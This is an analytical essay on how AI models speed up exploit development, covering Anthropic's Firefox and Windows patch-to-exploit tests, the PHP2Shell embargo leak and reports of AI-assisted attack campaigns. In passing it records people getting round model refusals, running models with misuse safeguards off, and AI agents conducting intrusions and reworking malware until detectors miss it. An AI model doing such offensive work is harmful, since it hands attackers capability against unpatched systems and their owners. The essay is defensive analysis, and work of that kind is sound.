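None of these searches measures how much protection closed source code provides, and their targets were not a representative sample of closed products. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* limits the company's closed-source research to products it has permission to examine, which favours large makers with bounty programmes. Those products have probably had more scrutiny than a cheap router or an old factory controller, so the results may understate how easy neglected products are to attack. Lee and colleagues, however, deliberately chose parts of Windows that others seemed to have overlooked, where flaws may have been easier to find.

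Failed searches of closed products are as hard to see as failed attempts to break secret ciphers. For open-source software, Anthropic reported both its attempts and its successes. It ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects, and the model took full control of the program in ten cases, a success rate of about 0.14%. Anthropic's account of the closed products gives no such figures.

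The most direct test would be to run the same agent on the same real program with the same budget, once with the source code and once without, and count the previously unknown flaws it finds each time. No published trial appears to do this. In their comparison, Doria and colleagues scored explanations of two small programs, not flaws found in real ones.

Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which Veritas, working from a program's binary, found and confirmed a memory error that Claude Code dismissed despite having the source code. Claude Code found the right place but overlooked a factor of eight in a calculation. This is the opposite of what would be expected if keeping source code secret made flaws harder to find, but because the two systems used different methods, the case shows only that a better method can outweigh the lack of source code.

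A fair trial would need programs the model has never seen and flaws nobody has planted in obvious places. Microsoft and other makers of closed software could run such a trial on their own products, because they have both the source code and the binary.

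## Patches, rumours and the secrecy of known flaws

A fix can show attackers a flaw they would otherwise have to search for. Anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them and work out which mistake the update corrects. The mistake remains on every system whose owner has not installed the update.

Suppose the maker of the door controller learns that it mishandles long messages, and sends out corrected firmware. A tool that decompiles and compares the two versions might mark the difference with a plus sign:

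```diff
  int FUN_0001b210(char *param_1, int param_2) {
+     if (64 < param_2) return -1;
      memcpy(&DAT_20001000, param_1, param_2);
      return 0;
  }
```

The names are meaningless, but the new line clearly rejects messages longer than 64 bytes, so an unpatched controller probably malfunctions when it receives one.

In practice, comparing the old and new versions of a program is messier, because an update often mixes security fixes with other changes, and recompiling can alter routines whose source code stayed the same. Whoever compares them has to find the security fix and work out how an outsider could reach the faulty code. Makers of closed software relied on this work being slow and on only a few experts being able to do it, which gave customers time to install the update.

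In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. They also mention that WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix. That gap is a poor measure of how long patch comparison takes, because WannaCry used an exploit that the NSA had built years before the fix.

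### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested whether models can do this work faster. They began with 18 fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programs embedded in web pages. Firefox is open source, and its maker, Mozilla, had added these fixes to the public code a median of 19 days before releasing them to users.

Each model received the change to the source code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and compiled copies from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the fix and withheld the security advisory and the original bug report. The models had no internet access and got three attempts at each flaw, each limited to three million tokens.

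A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old version and not the fixed one, which ruled out unrelated bugs. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript cannot normally reach, and it also had to work only on the old version.

Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It then built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and the last after about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 flaws and built two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. The other two models built none, and the oldest, Opus 4.5, triggered two flaws.

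Mythos Preview was also more consistent. When the researchers gave the three best models 50 attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft had fixed them in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. All 21 let someone with a limited account on a computer gain more control over it. The researchers gave the models a virtual machine running the vulnerable version of Windows, set to crash as soon as a program misused memory. To check each result, they recompiled the model's program and ran it on a fresh machine, and a second model looked for cheating.

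Without source code, Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It turned eight into exploits that gave a limited account full control of the computer, at a cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 triggered 15 flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13 each, but none of them built a complete exploit. Opus 4.8 came close several times, producing most of the necessary pieces but failing to combine them.

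The skilled group in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to build an exploit once it had a usable flaw. Mythos Preview's slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. The Anthropic times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw and exclude about two hours that the researchers spent preparing the decompiled files. An attacker would have to run dozens of attempts in parallel to match these times, but even one who needed several days would be much faster than the RAND group.

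In its advisories, Microsoft also predicts how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which helps customers decide what to fix first. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". A company that postpones such fixes is relying on an estimate of which flaws human experts would bother to exploit.

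### Why the results do not measure the value of hiding source code

Mythos Preview did about as well without source code as with it, but the two tests differed in several other ways, so the similar results don't show that hiding the source code achieved nothing.

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 18 in the JavaScript engine | 21 in the kernel |
| Code supplied | The change in source code, and compiled copies from before and after | Binaries from before and after, decompiled code, and a list of changes to each function |
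| Other help | Component name and severity rating | Debug symbols and Microsoft's advisory |
| Triggered by Mythos Preview | 14 (78%) | 18 (86%) |
| Triggered by Opus 4.8 | 11 (61%) | 15 (71%) |
| Exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 (44%) | 8 (38%) |
| Exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 (11%) | 0 |

The models working on Windows had help that those working on Firefox lacked. Microsoft's advisory described the type of flaw, and its public debug symbols supplied function names that would otherwise have been secret. The flaws also differed. A flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine may be harder to trigger than one in the kernel, or easier to exploit once triggered, and either difference could hide the effect of having the source code.

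The Windows result shows that withholding source code did not stop a strong model from using a patch. The same model would probably have more difficulty with a product whose maker publishes no symbols, describes its fixes vaguely and encrypts its updates.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no specialised expertise could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. This somewhat overstates their results. Thirteen of the 21 Windows flaws yielded no exploit, and the researchers set up the test machines and scripts themselves. They also ran the publicly available models with the safeguards against misuse switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

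However, limits on access to the best models may not last long. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, cites a September test by Anthropic in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 took control of a program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and none for the earlier GLM-5.2.

Building an exploit is also only one step of an attack. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the attacker still has to find suitable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run a program on the computer. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine running on its own, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences.

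### A rumour about an OCaml library

Software makers usually try to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. The finder reports it privately, and everyone who knows agrees to stay silent until a set date, an arrangement called an embargo. An embargo works only if outsiders do not find the flaw before then, and AI models make it more likely that they will.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, described a small example in August 2026. Someone privately reported a flaw in an OCaml web library on 11 August. The developers put a proposed fix on a public site for discussion on 14 August and released it on 20 August, according to a record from the Luxembourg security centre CIRCL (2026). About ten minutes after the proposed fix appeared, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving requests probing for this kind of flaw. Willison reports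 that such a fix would normally wait a week or two before release.

When Madhavapeddy then tried it himself, Anthropic's Claude Fable refused to help, but the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro found a way to exploit the flaw from only a rough description. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, this took under a minute. Madhavapeddy concludes that "just the *rumour* of a security issue" seems to be enough for attackers, in a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026).

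The probes and the experiment are evidence of different things, because whoever sent the probes could have read the proposed fix, which contains far more information than a rumour. Some of the probes may also have been coincidental, since automated scanners constantly test any website they can find for common kinds of flaw.

The experiment is better evidence about rumours, but it was an easy case. The library's source code was public, and Madhavapeddy already knew the answer, so he could give an accurate hint and recognise success. An attacker who hears that "something is wrong with the door controller" has much less information. One success also does not show how often such a search would fail.

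A good hint can save an attacker much of the work of finding a flaw. In Anthropic's OpenBSD search, only one of about 1,000 runs found the most serious flaw. Someone who knew which part of the program to examine could have skipped most of those runs. An embargo therefore has to hide a flaw's location and type as well as its details, which becomes harder as more people take part.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, a much larger embargo began to fail nearly two days before it was due to end. It covered two flaws in PHP, an open-source programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in.

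Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, relays an account by the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language. One of the PHP flaws had been known since an outside audit in 2024, but work on a fix stalled for months. Every possible fix risked breaking existing software or slowing it down, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server.

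On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported the flaws after an AI-assisted review, and fixing them became the PHP security team's top priority. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. Wiz, which used models from Google and OpenAI, found the first of them on 19 August and by the next day had confirmed that an attacker could use it to take over a website.

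At least four teams found the same PHP flaws independently or nearly so. In the RAND study, outsiders discovered and disclosed only about 5.7% of the group's flaws in a typical year. The two results are not directly comparable, because PHP is an unusually attractive target and its code is public. But when several well-equipped teams search the same program with similar models, its maker should allow for the possibility that others will find the same flaw before the embargo ends.

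The plan was to give the fix to the largest web hosts in advance and publish it on 22 October. But according to the Foundation's timeline, which Willison quotes, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October with an incorrect release time and an exaggerated severity score, though without technical details. The source was a forum user who had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

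The Foundation responded with a public warning at 19:30 and moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. It could not release the fix at once because the packages were not ready. At about 20:00 Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after the firm deleted it. The Foundation says the video sped up other people's attempts to build exploits, although none of the exploits it examined before the release worked.

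Early on 21 October, the software supplier Chainguard released products containing the fix, hours before everyone else. The Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix in binary form while other users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks had justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up. The dispute is about patch comparison. An early fix protects the customers who receive it, but attackers can compare it with the old version to look for the flaw before other users can update.

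Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. US security agencies urged everyone to install the fix immediately. In *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, published that evening, Stewart (2026) told customers of WordPress.com, a large web host, that their sites were already safe.

### What attackers did with the flaws

Somebody seems to have known about the flaws before the public leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, three days before the catalogue numbers appeared online and four days before the fix. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

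More attempts followed the leak. The security company OffSeq, which runs decoy servers (honeypots) that record attacks, saw its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix, roughly two hours after Calif's video appeared. Mass activity began soon after the fix came out, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

By 26 October a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had watched attackers take control of decoy servers 35 times. Karimi had set up those servers to be easy to attack, so the takeovers prove that the exploits could work, but not that they worked reliably on ordinary websites.

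At that point there were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim two days later. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network connected to the US government. If the report is right, the damage was real but limited to a few targets, far short of the wave of attacks many had feared.

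It is hard to say why that wave did not come. Whittaker credits the embargo, which largely held long enough for the biggest hosts to protect themselves, but also notes that the flaws were difficult to exploit. Attackers also could not reach the websites that had gone offline. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, published on 3 December, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. The low number of known victims is not enough to decide this, because the reaction may partly explain it.

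The difficulty of exploitation may have mattered a good deal. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attacks began about 90 minutes after WordPress, the popular website software, fixed a serious flaw on 17 July 2026. Anyone could use that flaw against a standard installation with a single anonymous request. Attackers tried PHP2Shell just as promptly but had much less success. By late October, Trail of Bits reportedly had an unpublished exploit that worked on standard servers under realistic conditions, so a skilled team may have been able to overcome the difficulty.

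### What faster patches can and cannot solve

If attackers learn of a flaw from its fix, they can use it on a particular system for

*T* − *B*

days, where *T* is the number of days from the fix becoming public to its installation there, and *B* is the number of days they need to build an exploit. If *B* is larger than *T*, that system is safe from attacks based on the fix.

Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, as an example of a fairly fast schedule. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's computers, and forces a restart on day 11. When an exploit took 30 days to build, a computer that restarted on day 11 was patched 19 days before the exploit was ready. If an exploit takes six hours, the same computer is exposed for nearly 11 days. The caretaker who updates the door controller after six months used to leave it exposed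 for about 150 days, and now leaves it exposed for about 180. The controller's exposure grows by more days than the computer's, but the controller was already open to attack for most of the six months, whereas the computer used to be safe.

For owners who are slow to update, the lower cost of building an exploit matters more than the faster speed. An exploit that costs $2,000 may be worth building even for an obscure product, so old equipment that owners rarely update is a particular concern.

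Makers can shorten *T* by releasing a fix as soon as it becomes visible. Mozilla recently moved from roughly monthly to weekly minor releases, which should reduce the time fixes sit in its public code before reaching users. The OCaml developers could have avoided six days of exposure by discussing their fix in private. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy now proposes private development, continuous releases and filters that block attacks before they reach an unpatched server.

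Installation is harder to speed up. Companies often test an update first in case it crashes their systems, and many updates require downtime, as Axios notes. During the PHP emergency, some operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

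The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. The PHP Project supports only version 8.2 and later. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which disclosed an unsupported version.

Releasing a patch quickly also doesn't help while only attackers know about the flaw. In April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a control panel that many web hosts use, fixed a flaw. Attackers had been trying to exploit it since at least 23 February, about 64 days earlier, according to webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). Installing the update within an hour would not have helped servers that attackers had already entered.

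Makers cannot always hurry a fix, either. The PHP team had hesitated since 2024 partly because it feared choosing a bad solution. A month after the emergency release, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported that another flaw had reopened the route the October fix had closed. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the number of flaws as well as patching faster, for example by rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent most memory errors. That would take much longer than issuing a patch, but it would leave fewer flaws whose fixes attackers could learn from.

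## Whether non-state attackers now have state-level capability

Governments used to employ specialists for months to do the kind of work that Mythos Preview did on Microsoft's patches for a few thousand dollars. Many people conclude that criminals, activists and other small groups can now attack as states do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Expert skill was the scarce input that kept most groups from attacking as states do.
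2. Language models now supply that skill.
3. Non-state groups can obtain the models.
4. Therefore non-state groups can do what only states could do before.

The conclusion follows only if skill was all that these groups lacked. State-level capability is the combined ability to find unknown flaws, build reliable exploits, study a chosen target, stay hidden and sustain an operation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small group has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw, a 20% chance of turning it into an exploit, and an even chance at each of the other three stages. If the stages are independent, its chance of overall success is

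0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025

or 1 in 400. A model that raises the first two figures to 80% lifts the total to 8%, which is 32 times better. A state service with an 80% chance at every stage would still do much better, at about 33%. Even a model that never failed to find and exploit a flaw would leave the small group at 12.5%.

States use the same models as non-state attackers, so a small group could match what an intelligence service did in 2020 and still be far behind what that service does now.

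### Which models attackers can get

Anthropic says it has found no malicious cyber activity on its restricted Mythos models or its newer Fable models. The attackers in its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. Restricting access therefore seems to have worked so far, although Anthropic can count only the attempts it noticed.

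Public models are much easier to get, even for someone the developer would ban. Programs use a model through an API key, a password that the developer also uses to identify whom to bill. According to Anthropic, a lone political activist ran a hacking campaign for a month using only stolen keys. The keys' owners paid for the activist's requests, which were mixed in with their own.

Open-weight models need no key, so their quality matters a great deal for the third premise. The security company Forescout tested models in 2025 and again in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, 55% of models failed basic vulnerability research in 2025 and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, all the models completed the research tasks and half could build a working exploit on their own. Forescout tested 50 models, including commercial,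 open-source and underground ones.

The two most capable models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. Both could find and exploit flaws without elaborate instructions, so inexperienced attackers could use them. DeepSeek 3.2, also open-weight, completed the basic tasks for less than $0.70. The models changed between the two rounds, so the figures show what attackers could choose from each year, not how much any one model improved. The figures also depend on how hard the tasks were, and finding a flaw in a test exercise can be much easier than finding one in a real product.

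Forescout's researchers used AI models to find four new flaws in OpenNDS, an open-source program that runs login pages for public Wi-Fi. One was in code where the researchers had missed it when they analysed the code by hand. Rik Ferguson, a vice president at the company, described the models as "exceeding human capability", but one missed flaw is weak evidence for that claim. The researchers had also added their own extensions to the agent program they used.

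Niels Provos, a security engineer, reported similar work in August 2026 on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Provos built an open-source agent program, IronCurtain, to see whether ordinary models could match the discoveries Anthropic had reported with Mythos Preview. He began with the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which he had introduced in 1998. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw in the source code but could not demonstrate it. With some steering, Claude Opus 4.6 then crashed a test machine. This was easier than the original discovery because Provos already knew which code to examine.

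His later results are more impressive. IronCurtain found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In one, the open-weight GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw and produced a proof of concept without human guidance. To judge how serious the flaw was, Provos worked through it himself with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. The model refused to build an exploit, and when he tried to get around the refusal, it stopped again partway through, so he did not get a complete one.

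An investigation cost about $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet. GLM 5.1 cost about as much as Sonnet, though it processed nearly three times as many tokens. Like the $50 for the OpenBSD run, these figures are not prices per flaw.

Provos ran GLM 5.1 on the servers of its developer, Z.AI, which could in principle have watched what he was doing. A smaller model that he hoped to run on a workstation could not do the work. An attacker who wants to avoid supervision therefore still needs expensive hardware, or a company willing to rent it out without asking what it is for. Provos is also an expert, and all the programs were open source, so his work does not show what a beginner could do with a closed product.

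Open models may not be far behind restricted ones. In the September test that Willison cites, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. On SRE-Bench, however, the open-weight models did far worse than the best commercial ones.

### Anthropic's cases

Access does not show what attackers have achieved. Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The news site CyberScoop summarised it under the headline *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026). However, the most extensive case was suspected state espionage against more than 20 organisations, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with Russian intelligence.

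| Operator | What AI did | What people did | Attempts and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group | Ran much of the phishing, rebuilt detected malware, sorted stolen data | Chose individual targets and refined the automated process | More than 20 organisations targeted; mail taken from at least eight |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | Looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, scouted networks | Developed the system, used its output, took part in break-ins | About 50 organisations targeted; three intrusions described |
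| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Searched for exposed passwords, explored networks, extracted data | Set goals and extorted victims | Multiple breaches, one of which exposed about 200 customers of a software supplier |
| Lone French-speaking activist | Helped build an exploit, scouted targets, reviewed code | Directed the agents | 42 targets tracked; at least 14 entered |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked web applications, partly unsupervised | Defined each target | One AI vendor's keys stolen; about 30 AI companies attacked in four days |

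"Targeted" is a broad term here, since the 20 organisations in the Russian case include some that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. The students' group scouted governments in the Middle East, Europe and South-East Asia, but Anthropic says it directed its hands-on efforts only at victims in China. The group also retrieved citizens' records from a South-East Asian government agency, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement unless the agents did it largely by themselves.

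It is unclear whether the students count as non-state attackers. Anthropic describes their work as espionage and says that some of the material they collected matched state intelligence priorities, but does not say that a government directed them. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive operations. Anthropic calls the group an "exploit foundry" but does not report that the group sold any exploits.

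The ShinyHunters affiliates and the activist are better evidence for the argument. In the ShinyHunters case, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours. These tokens let software act as a signed-in user. The activist, working alone with stolen keys, got into the systems of 14 organisations and built a searchable database of people linked to a political movement. A group without AI could have done these things, but would probably have needed more people and more time.

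### Google's reports

Google's analysts have seen attackers use AI for more of their work during 2026. The February report in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* series (2026) described how AI had made attackers more productive at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. In May the group identified, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but that Google's discovery may have prevented this. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* says that the attacker was a criminal and that the exploit was meant to bypass two-factor authentication.

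The September edition described a completed attack in which an attacker with a suspected financial motive broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used agents to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that the agents fixed errors and changed network addresses without an operator. But the attacker had broken in before assembling the agents, and people had written the agents' instructions.

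SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* presented this case as a sign that small groups can operate on the scale of states. The comparison is the journalist's wording rather than a quote from Google, and it concerns only scale. Stealing thousands of credentials quickly takes a different ability from spending a year inside a defence ministry undetected.

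In November the group reported that agentic attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one attack framework had written and launched exploits without human input. The flaws it targeted already had patches, so the framework is evidence of what can happen during the patch gap, not of an ability to find zero-days.

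### Finding flaws and building exploits

The students' group provides the most direct evidence that a small team can now find unknown flaws in closed products. Its agents worked on network appliances' firmware and binaries, some of which the makers had encrypted. One of its projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Such candidates are often worthless, but the group also used its own laboratory to confirm several new flaws in a major security product, and it built working exploits for several families of appliances. It then tried exploits on government appliances, but Anthropic does not report that any of these attempts succeeded.

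The activist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress against at least four websites. WordPress is open source, so secrecy did not protect it. Together with the criminal exploit that Google found in May, the case shows that non-state attackers can sometimes obtain new exploits with AI's help. None of the reports gives the number of failed attempts, so the reliability of these exploits is unknown.

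Non-state groups have also obtained advanced exploits without building them, as the criminals who used EternalBlue did in 2017. Most attackers do not need a new exploit. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, notes that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware. Weaknesses in how organisations check users' identities contributed materially to almost 90% of the cases that Palo Alto Networks investigated. Stolen passwords, exposed services and unpatched devices similarly accounted for most of the break-ins in Anthropic's cases.

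The second premise is therefore partly right about flaws and exploits, but this skill was probably not what held most criminals back.

### Studying a chosen target

Models seem very good at making sense of a network once they are inside it. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic writes that operators often do not understand each victim's systems and leave the details to the model. Anthropic concludes that "security through obscurity" is no longer viable, because agents can quickly interpret even unusual configurations.

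A company's unpublished network layout is a different kind of obscurity from hidden source code. Intruders used to spend days working out where the valuable data was, which gave defenders time to notice them. If an AI agent does the same work in three hours, a company that relied on that delay has lost some protection, even if all its software is open source.

The suspected Russian group went much further in pursuing particular people. To reach Ukrainian officials and drone makers, it compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, then combined the hotels' guest records with data from guests' devices. It also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, recovering the product's architecture, its parts list and details of an unannounced model. AI helped the group, as did its knowledge of which hotels, people and companies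 mattered to the war.

The ShinyHunters affiliates did not need to breach any particular target. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, searched them for passwords left in the code, and broke into whichever organisations he or she could reach with those passwords. The activist was more selective, targeting organisations connected with European politics, but could move on if one was too hard to break into. None of the non-state cases resembles Stuxnet, whose makers needed equipment to rehearse on and inside knowledge of one particular plant.

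### Staying hidden and keeping going

The Russian group also had agents watch for signs that security products had detected its malware, then modify the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders normally create more work for attackers each time they learn to detect a tool, and automation could remove much of that work. Anthropic qualifies this with "at least in theory" and does not report how long the rebuilt malware went unnoticed on victims' computers.

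Some of the criminals were careless. A ShinyHunters affiliate exposed one of the servers used in the attacks, along with several control passwords. Such a person can still post the wrong file publicly, even if a model writes stealthy code for them.

The students' agents kept records between sessions and continued working while the students were away, so a small group can keep an operation running with little labour. Sustaining one for years is harder. SecurityWeek mentions a Chinese-linked espionage campaign against North American research institutions that lasted several years, whereas the activist's campaign ran for about a month. A state can pay a team for years, replace people who leave and protect its members from arrest. Cheaper labour makes the team easier to pay for, but it doesn't help a group replace members or protect them from arrest.

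### Efficiency and effectiveness

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Lawfare, 2026), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that automation mostly makes attackers faster. He distinguishes efficiency, or doing more with less, from effectiveness, which means reliably getting in, producing the intended result and avoiding detection. He writes that attackers have to deceive, and that language models are better at detection, which is the defenders' task. Models tend to reproduce familiar patterns, which defenders can learn to recognise. They also make unpredictable mistakes, which are most damaging in a delicate operation against a well-defended target.

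Maschmeyer calls the result an "Automation Gap", which favours defenders more as the stakes rise. Large organisations have more data to train their defensive models, while advanced attackers may get worse results from automation than from careful manual work. On this view, AI will help criminals attack poorly protected victims but make conflict between states less intense.

Maschmeyer tests the theory on several cases. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for 80–90% of the work in attacks on about 30 targets, but only a few succeeded. The agents relied almost entirely on known open-source tools and sometimes invented credentials. In another case, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, and the security company Gambit claimed that AI had given individuals "the operational leverage of a nation-state". Maschmeyer points out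 that the attackers had to guide the models with more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, another group had stolen over 15 times as much data from the same government without AI.

The comparison with the earlier theft is a good answer to Gambit, because it shows that ordinary hackers could achieve such a result. But we learn little from it about how many people could have done so. If AI let a few people do what previously took a large, experienced group, the number of potential attackers has grown even though the attack itself is no worse.

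Efficiency and effectiveness are also hard to separate when an attacker can choose among many victims. The activist entered at least 14 of 42 targets, or one in three. If that were the chance for every target and the results were independent, someone who needed one particular organisation would fail two times out of three. Someone content with any of ten organisations would get into at least one with probability

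1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

For that attacker, low-effort attempts are almost as good as skilled ones. Maschmeyer's distinction matters much more for a state that wants a specific ministry's files, and his theory predicts that AI helps least in such cases.

Parts of Maschmeyer's argument already seem out of date. When he published it on 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic described Mythos Preview, he still thought people were better than models at finding the most valuable flaws. That is hard to maintain after the attacks on Safari, Chrome and Linux that Anthropic described in October. The Russian group's self-repairing malware also fits poorly with the claim that models are bad at deception, although nobody has published how well it worked.

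The theory requires, among other conditions, that owners patch the flaws defenders find. Maschmeyer acknowledges that attackers may win otherwise. Many owners patch slowly or never, so his prediction is more convincing for a large bank than for a town council with an old web server.

### Who gains most

Maschmeyer expects AI to make the most difference to small groups with few resources. CSIS disagrees about such groups, because it finds that inexperienced criminals often cannot tell when a model has made a mistake and so cannot use what it produces. Criminals can pay as little as $300 to subscribe to a service that writes malicious code, but the code often contains serious errors. Two families of ransomware had the same encryption flaws because the same criminal chatbot had supplied their templates.

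CSIS expects moderately skilled groups to benefit most from AI. They know enough to check and use a model's work, but previously lacked the people to do that work quickly on a large scale. CSIS cites the security company CrowdStrike, which puts the Akira ransomware group and North Korea in this category. Advanced state groups gain less because they already had the skills. For example, Russia's Fancy Bear built AI into a piece of malware, but CrowdStrike saw no meaningful improvement in effectiveness.

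Anthropic's cases fit this account better than they fit the idea of complete beginners with state-level capability. The students were training in computing, and at least one had professional experience. The activist built a custom scanner and managed several agents at once. The novices in the NDSS experiment were not complete beginners either. Complete beginners may still benefit, but nobody seems to have measured this properly.

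Schneier thinks non-state attackers will have state-level capability. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, on Schneier on Security, he distinguishes skill, which is knowing how to do something, from ability, which is being able to get it done. The two were almost the same until computers separated them. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier considers the claim partly bravado, but it rested on real knowledge. "Script kiddies", by contrast, ran tools that others had written and barely understood them. AI widens the gap between skill and ability because, unlike a fixed tool, it can adapt to a new system.

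He worries mainly about who these people are. A doctor knows how to poison someone, but long training usually also teaches professional ethics. People who get the ability from a model skip the training and may never join a community with rules. This is plausible, though skilled people have also built ransomware, and many have attacked other countries on their government's orders.

Schneier also expects safeguards on commercial models to delay attackers only briefly, because he considers smaller open models, especially several working together, "just as good". The SRE-Bench results do not support that claim for difficult reverse engineering, and Provos's smallest model failed completely. But Schneier's prediction requires only that open models become good enough for common attacks, and some may already be.

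CSIS and Schneier are partly describing different periods. CSIS bases its account on groups that were active in 2025 and early 2026, when models made more mistakes that a user had to catch. An agent that tests its own exploits, as the students' agent did, needs less checking. If such agents become common, the advantage of moderately skilled groups over beginners should shrink.

### Attacks that nobody reports

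Anthropic can observe only people who use its models, so it misses attackers who run open-weight models on their own hardware. Attackers who fear a ban have the most reason to switch to those models. Google has more sources. According to CyberInsider, Google's September findings also drew on incident investigations by its subsidiary Mandiant and on tracking of known groups. But Mandiant can investigate an intrusion only after someone notices it, so the most successful attacks are the least likely to be counted.

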